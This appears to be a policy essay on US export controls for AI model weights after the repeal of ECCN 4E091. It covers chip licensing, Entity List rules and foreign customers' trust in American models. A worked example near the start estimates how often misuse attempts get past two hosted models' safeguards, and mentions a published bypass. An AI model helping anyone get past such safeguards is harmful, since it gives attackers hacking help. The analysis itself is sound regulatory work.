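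Some dangers affect only one company. If a hostile government had obtained access to one developer's model through a reseller, officials could act against that developer alone. Equal treatment would then mean acting the same way against the next developer with a similar leak.

### Two models with the same score

Suppose two American companies offer hosted models, A and B. With their safeguards off, each solves 60 of 100 hacking tasks. Model A's safeguards stop 99 per cent of attempts to misuse it, and Model B's stop 80 per cent. Both companies close an account after 20 attempts.

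An attempt succeeds if it gets past the safeguards and the model then solves the task. The chance of success is 0.01 × 0.6 = 0.006 for Model A and 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12 for Model B. If attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in 20 is 1 − 0.994²⁰, or about 11 per cent, for A and 1 − 0.88²⁰, or about 92 per cent, for B. Suppose a published rule restricts hosted access when this 20-attempt chance is above 25 per cent, and requires a licence to export weights when the model without safeguards solves more than half of the tasks.

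| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Public access to the hosted model | Allowed | Restricted until the safeguards improve |
| Export of the weights | Licence needed | Licence needed |

Equal treatment allows different results for hosted access to models A and B, because B's weaker safeguards let its users get more help. The two models' weights need the same treatment, because anyone who has the weights can remove the safeguards. If B's developer improves its safeguards to match A's, public access to B should be restored without further negotiation.

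Suppose that A's developer has publicly criticised the government and is slow to return calls, while B's developer agrees to everything. Officials could reasonably let B's developer accept its restriction in a written agreement instead of an order, but they could not waive B's restriction or impose one on A. If someone published a bypass that always worked on A, each attempt would have a 60 per cent chance of success, and an attacker would almost certainly succeed within 20 attempts. Officials could then restrict A that night, and would have to check whether the same bypass worked on B.

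## What the removal of the weight control changed

A published entry on the control list at least applies to every developer whose model fits the description. The United States removed its only entry for model weights in two steps, 18 months apart, and did not replace it.

### An announcement, then a repeal

The first step was a BIS press release of 13 May 2025, *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025). Under Secretary Kessler had told enforcement officials not to enforce the rule, and BIS planned to publish a formal repeal and a replacement. BIS objected that the rule would have burdened companies and harmed relations with dozens of countries "by downgrading them to second-tier status". ECCN 4E091 stayed in the Code of Federal Regulations because a press release cannot repeal a regulation.

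Even the announcement was unclear about whether the repeal had happened. GAO noticed that Commerce had "announced" a rescission in the web version but "initiated" one in the PDF. Commerce explained that it had only begun the process of repeal. In May 2026, answering a request from Senator Elizabeth Warren, GAO accepted that the repeal was not yet final but concluded that the blanket policy of non-enforcement was itself a rule, which Commerce had to send to Congress before it could take effect. Commerce argued that it was only telling the public how it would use its discretion, but GAO pointed to Commerce's own prediction that the policy would have a "significant positive impact on the marketplace and third parties".

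The law firm Pillsbury warned exporters that the rule was still legally in effect and that the government has five years to bring a case under ECRA. If a developer had sent covered weights to a bank in São Paulo in June 2025, a later administration could in theory have brought a case until June 2030. The bank might also have been liable, because the EAR prohibit knowingly storing or using an illegally exported item. Both could have argued that they had relied on the press release, so the risk was probably small, but a cautious company still had to check its exports against the unenforced rule.

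In the second step, the interim final rule of 19 November 2026, BIS rescinded the worldwide licence requirement and the other changes made by the AI Diffusion Rule, which it said had "never been enforced". Morrison Foerster lists 4E091 and several licence exceptions among the deletions. BIS kept an exception for chip manufacturing and the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips, neither of which controls weights. Deleting 4E091 also ended the provisions that depended on it, such as the product rule for weights trained abroad, the security conditions for storing them and the red flag for cloud providers.

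Many writers date the repeal to 2025. Thompson Hine (2025) reported in May that Commerce "was rescinding" the rule, but that the formal notice was still to come. Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026) calls the first step an "informal rescission" and notes that BIS planned the formal one for the fiscal year ending in September 2026. Companies could stop worrying much about the control after the informal rescission, but the law did not change until the formal one.

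### Controls that remain

Closed weights now appear to be EAR99 items, unless an older entry describes a particular model. Weights that are in the United States or of US origin are still subject to the EAR, including its rules on who receives an item and how they use it.

A developer needs a licence to send weights to most parties on the Entity List, and the penalties for violations can be severe even when the item is a file. In July 2025 the design software company Cadence admitted exporting chip-design software, among other things, to an alias of China's National University of Defense Technology, which is on the list. According to Miller & Chevalier, it faced penalties and forfeitures of $140 million. BIS tried to extend the list to companies at least half owned by listed parties, but suspended the change during trade talks with China. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of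 End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolongs the suspension to 10 January 2027. Until then, an unlisted subsidiary of a listed Chinese company can generally receive weights without a licence, unless the developer knows that the subsidiary will pass them to its parent.

The rules on military intelligence and weapons of mass destruction also apply to EAR99 items. In a policy statement from the same day as the 2025 press release, BIS (2025) explained how these rules apply to training AI models for companies based in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo. A supplier may need a licence to provide chips to a cloud provider for such training if it knows that the model will be used for military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. An American who knows this may also need a licence to give the training any "support". BIS did not mention weights, but an American who supplied a finished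 model as the starting point for the training would seem to be supporting it.

WilmerHale's *US Export Controls on “AI Diffusion” Officially Paused* (2025) points out that the guidance is not a regulation, but that it gives exporters "knowledge" of the risk, which makes it harder for them to claim later that they were unaware. Miller & Chevalier thought the policy potentially broader than the control BIS was dropping. It does cover many more activities, including ordinary cloud services, but only when someone knows about the forbidden use. 4E091 would have required a licence even for a sale to a harmless company in China.

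Other controls limit who can make a frontier model. Exporters still need licences to send advanced chips to Chinese companies, and the November rule extends the requirement to chips for foreign data centres that rent large amounts of computing power to those companies. BIS adds up the capacity of data centres that work as one system, so an operator can't avoid the threshold by dividing a cluster between two linked buildings. The rule also covers existing data centres that start serving such customers later. Operators that already serve them have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence.

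A Chinese company can still do substantial training below the threshold of 12,000,000 TPP. That much capacity can perform up to 7.5 × 10¹⁷ 16-bit operations a second. At 40 per cent of peak speed, it would perform about 9.5 × 10²⁴ operations in a year, just under a tenth of the old threshold of 10²⁶ for weights. If training efficiency improves sixfold a year, a year's training at this capacity could match a 10²⁶ model after about 16 months. If it improves threefold, that would take about 26 months. The rule is therefore a real obstacle to training at the frontier, but a much weaker one to catching up with the models BIS had in mind in January 2025.

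The November rule does not restrict a Chinese customer who only uses a model on an American company's servers. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, an alert from the law firm Wiley, concludes that the rule narrows BIS's old position on cloud services without overturning it.

One remaining product rule, a 2020 rule aimed at Huawei, might reach some weights trained abroad. In June 2026 BIS fined the German company Bosch about $36 million over sensors and automotive software that two subsidiaries had produced for Huawei or its affiliates. The plants contained equipment and microcontrollers made with American technology, and BIS treated these as "major components", which brought the German products under the rule. BIS could try the same argument against a foreign developer that trained a model for Huawei on chips made with American technology, though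 it doesn't seem to have done so.

The Economic Espionage Act of 1996 makes it a crime to steal a trade secret, with up to 15 years in prison if the thief intends to benefit a foreign government. The owner must have taken "reasonable measures" to keep the information secret, which gives developers a reason to guard their weights. But the act doesn't restrict a developer that chooses to sell its weights. It applies to a theft abroad only if the thief is an American citizen, permanent resident or organisation, or if someone committed part of the offence in the United States. A Brazilian who copied weights from a data centre in Brazil might therefore face only Brazilian law.

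### Cases before and after

The table compares the law since 19 November 2026 with 4E091 as it would have applied if BIS had enforced it. It assumes a closed model that is well above the old threshold and ahead of the best published model.

| Case | Under 4E091 | Present law |
|---|---|---|
| American developer copies weights to its own data centre in Brazil | No licence if the site meets the security conditions | No licence and no security conditions under the EAR |
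| American developer sells a copy to a Brazilian bank | Licence needed, with a presumption of denial | No licence |
| American developer sells a copy to a company in China | Licence needed, with a presumption of denial | No licence, unless the buyer is on the Entity List or the developer knows of a prohibited use |
| American developer gives the weights to a Brazilian employee in California | No licence for a permanent regular employee | No licence |
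| Intruder steals the weights and sends them to China | Theft and an unlicensed export | Theft; an export violation only if another control covers the recipient or use |
| French developer that trained on US-technology chips sells a copy to a Brazilian bank | US licence needed, with a presumption of denial | Normally outside US jurisdiction |

The rules on recipients and uses apply to exports from the United States in every row of the table, and an "is informed" letter could add a licence requirement to any of those exports.

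The biggest change is that an American company may now sell its best closed model to an ordinary commercial buyer in Shanghai without a licence, although the buyer would need one for advanced American chips to run it on. The November rule created a similar mismatch for Brazil, where the bank in São Paulo can receive the weights without a licence but exporters now need one to send it the chips.

The repeal changes almost nothing for employees, because 4E091 exempted regular staff. It also changes little for intruders, since an export licence requirement would hardly have deterred someone willing to commit computer crime and espionage. The 2025 control could have made theft harder only through its security conditions.

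### Copies and security abroad

Developers may now move weights abroad without a licence, a definite legal change that critics of the repeal can cite. There is no public count of how many developers have done so, and 4E091 would not have produced a full count either.

More copies of model weights will probably be kept abroad, partly because the US government wants American AI to spread. According to Miller & Chevalier, the AI Action Plan of July 2025 calls for exporting the "full AI technology stack", including models, to countries that join an American alliance. A year later, BIS relaxed some export rules for the United Arab Emirates. Developers that serve customers from data centres in the Emirates or Brazil will often want to keep the weights close to those customers.

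Sales to adversaries are less likely. A buyer with a copy can resell access or give the file away, so a company whose revenue depends on keeping its weights private has a strong reason to refuse. This protects the public only while the company's interests match the country's, and a developer close to bankruptcy might accept the offer.

The repeal also ended the plan to require guards, vetting and restricted connections wherever developers stored covered weights under the exception. Developers still have some security duties. Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires adequate cybersecurity for general-purpose models with systemic risk and for their physical infrastructure. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish how they protect unreleased weights. These duties are looser because both laws are less detailed than the 2025 conditions and SB 53 sets no minimum standard of protection.

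A rough calculation shows how much a minimum security standard could reduce the risk of theft. If a developer stores its weights at ten sites, each with an independent 3 per cent chance of theft in a year, the chance of at least one theft is 1 − 0.97¹⁰, or about 26 per cent. If strict security lowers the chance at each site to 1 per cent, the overall chance falls to about 10 per cent. These rates are invented, and the benefit would be smaller if developers already protected their sites as well as the rule required. Leading companies may do so, but outsiders can't tell from a published description whether a particular building in the Gulf is secure.

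### Discretion and uncertainty

Without a list entry, a developer can no longer look up when the weights of a general-purpose model need a licence, even by the crude measure of training compute. Officials can still impose a requirement by letter, as they did in June 2026. 4E091 was still in the Code when Lutnick signed that letter, so it is not an example of officials using discretion to fill the gap left by a removed rule, though it is often cited as one. Enforcing the entry would not have prevented the letter either, because BIS had deliberately left hosted access uncontrolled in 2025.

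The uncertainty is real, whatever caused it. Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026) reports that the prospectus for Anthropic's share offering warned investors that the government's actions and attitudes could cause lost revenue, disruption and reputational harm. Because a prospectus warns of things that may never happen, this is good evidence that the company and its lawyers take the risk seriously, but it is little help in estimating how much business the company has lost.

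*Sovereign by necessity?* distinguishes this risk from an ordinary outage because a provider can't restore access that the law requires it to withdraw. Paying for backup servers doesn't help a customer if the provider isn't allowed to run the model on any of them.

One measurement suggests the immediate harm to users was small. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (2026) uses the loss and return of Fable 5 as a natural experiment on people who write software with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. Many Fable users moved to Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 69.2 per cent on SWE-Bench Pro, a software engineering test, compared with Fable's 80.0 per cent. The study tracks finished work through users' proposed code changes, and found that the higher-scoring model did not lead to more of it. An unrelated event could explain the result only if it affected Fable users alone,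 began on 12 June and ended on 1 July.

But the users had Fable 5 for only three days before it disappeared, so few could have rebuilt their work around it, and they still had Anthropic's other models. The result is therefore weak evidence about a company such as Legion, which had built a product on the model, or about a customer who might lose every American model at once.

### Foreign customers after June 2026

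The most serious claim about the June letter is that it gave foreign customers a reason not to depend on American AI. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, argue that the letter caused a loss of trust that will be hard to repair, even though Commerce withdrew it. They cite three releases that followed. Z.ai published GLM-5.2 the next day. Rio de Janeiro's city government then published a model built on Alibaba's Qwen, and Japan's Sakana advertised its Fugu Ultra model as having "frontier capability without the risk of export controls".

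Graylin and Rosenwasser write that none of this was coincidence. They are probably right about Sakana's advertising, but nobody trains and prepares a model like GLM-5.2 overnight. The letter could have affected how these developers timed and sold their models, but not their decision to build them. The releases also show what sellers thought would appeal to customers, not what customers bought.

European customers said the letter had alarmed them. The French telecoms company Orange took it as proof that Europe needs AI services it can control, according to 商傳媒's *美國AI管制催化歐洲企業轉向多角化佈局 防範供應鏈風險* (2026), a Taiwanese article that draws on Reuters interviews. Computer Weekly's *US suspension of Anthropic models prompts AI sovereignty calls* (2026) describes similar worries in Britain about relying too heavily on American technology.

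The same European companies had begun to diversify before the letter. At a Paris trade fair in mid-June, executives from Siemens, Renault and Orange said they already used a mix of American, Chinese and European models. Siemens named DeepSeek and Qwen, along with Nvidia's Nemotron. Orange compared running a Chinese model on its own machines to buying a painting in China and taking it home, since the model sends no data back. Octave Klaba, head of the French cloud company OVHcloud, admitted that Europe had few strong open models, so customers who wanted an open model mostly ended up with a Chinese one.

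Cost was also driving these companies towards cheaper models. Orange expected its managers to be obsessed with token prices for the rest of the year, and noted that Uber had used up its 2026 token budget in four months. A Renault spokesperson said rising costs were making the company change its strategy. If these companies buy less from American developers next year, it will be hard to say how much of the drop is due to Lutnick.

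The best usage figures come from OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models through one connection. Graylin and Rosenwasser report that Chinese open models rose from under 2 per cent of its traffic in late 2024 to about 61 per cent of use among the top models in 2026. Most of that rise came before the letter. On 2 June, ten days before the letter, the investor Tunguz put open models from all countries at 69.1 per cent of the traffic he could classify. Fortune (2026) found that the four most-used models in the week of the letter were all Chinese, and Lutnick sent the letter only on that Friday evening.

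These figures show a strong trend towards Chinese models but no visible effect of the letter. They also come from developers who can switch models by changing a line of code, which is much harder for a bank that has spent a year testing one. To isolate an effect, researchers would need to compare foreign and American customers before and after 12 June. For example, if Chinese models' share of use rose by 8 percentage points among foreign customers and 5 among American ones, the letter's threat to foreigners might account for the 3-point difference. Nobody seems to have published such a comparison.

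Outside OpenRouter, customers have been slower to leave. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) finds that the use of both open and closed models grew after the Chinese model's release in January 2025, and that many users still pay several times the open-model price. It attributes this to the cost of switching and to customers wanting a supplier they can hold responsible. Some American firms, which had no reason to fear a ban on foreigners, have nevertheless moved work to Chinese models to save money.

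Customers clearly report a loss of trust, but it does not yet show up in measurements of their behavior. Large companies often sign contracts for a year or more, so an effect could take until 2027 to appear.

The repeal of 4E091 might help American developers win these customers back. A company that holds a copy of the weights can keep using the model if the US government cuts off the hosted version. The consulting firm Capgemini says many AI suppliers are already changing their products so that European customers depend less on remote access. Under 4E091, a German company could have received a copy of the weights under the exception, but an Indian or Brazilian one would have faced a presumption of denial. Now the developer can offer a copy to all three, if it is willing to risk losing control of the file.

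### Whether to leave the gap

BIS never enforced the rule, so supporters of the repeal can correctly say that it made little difference between 18 and 19 November 2026. An enforced control might still have been useful.

The threshold is a better argument against reviving the entry unchanged. By a simple count, most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, so the entry would not have covered them. Reviving it would put heavy restrictions on an arbitrary selection of strong models.

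The burden on allies is a good reason to change the list of favoured countries but a weaker one to drop the weight control, since BIS could have added Poland, India and Brazil to the list. The complaint about "second-tier status" also came mainly from the limits on chips. BIS continued to restrict friendly countries when it repealed the rule, and its November rule added chip licence requirements for Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand.

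The case for concentrating on chips is stronger because a few governments can control most of the supply. American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips* reports that chips from three American companies, Nvidia, Google and Amazon, made up 96 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity in late 2025. The United States, Europe and Japan together account for 89 per cent of the value added in chipmaking equipment.

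Chip controls also have gaps, including smuggling and purchases through subsidiaries. The clearest harm from the slow repeal may have been such a gap. The 2025 announcement left companies unsure whether older licence requirements still applied to Chinese firms' foreign subsidiaries. BIS confirmed on 31 May 2026 that they did, but officials disagreed about whether there had ever been a gap, according to Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026). If there was, these subsidiaries may have bought some of Nvidia's best chips without a licence. That would matter more than any copy of weights known to have left the country in that time.

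Chip controls also work best before a model exists. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) observes that they may slow the training of future models but can't stop a Chinese laboratory from publishing weights it has already trained. They also do little about an American model whose weights have leaked. At the chip speed and rental price assumed earlier, a training run of 10²⁶ operations would cost roughly $440 million. Someone who obtains the weights avoids that expense and needs only enough chips to run the model.

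The main argument against leaving the gap is that the loss of the most dangerous files would be permanent, and the government currently has no rule through which it would learn where they are. However, developers have strong commercial reasons to keep the files safe, and foreign open models limit how long any secret stays valuable.

A much narrower control could address the worst cases. BIS could require a licence only for recipients whose headquarters or parent company is in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo. It could ask developers to report other foreign copies and meet a basic security standard. The bank in São Paulo could still buy its copy, and the data centre near Dublin would need a form and an inspection instead of a licence. A sale in Shanghai would again need a licence. BIS would still have to decide which models to cover, and it could not simply return to the old threshold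 of 10²⁶ operations.
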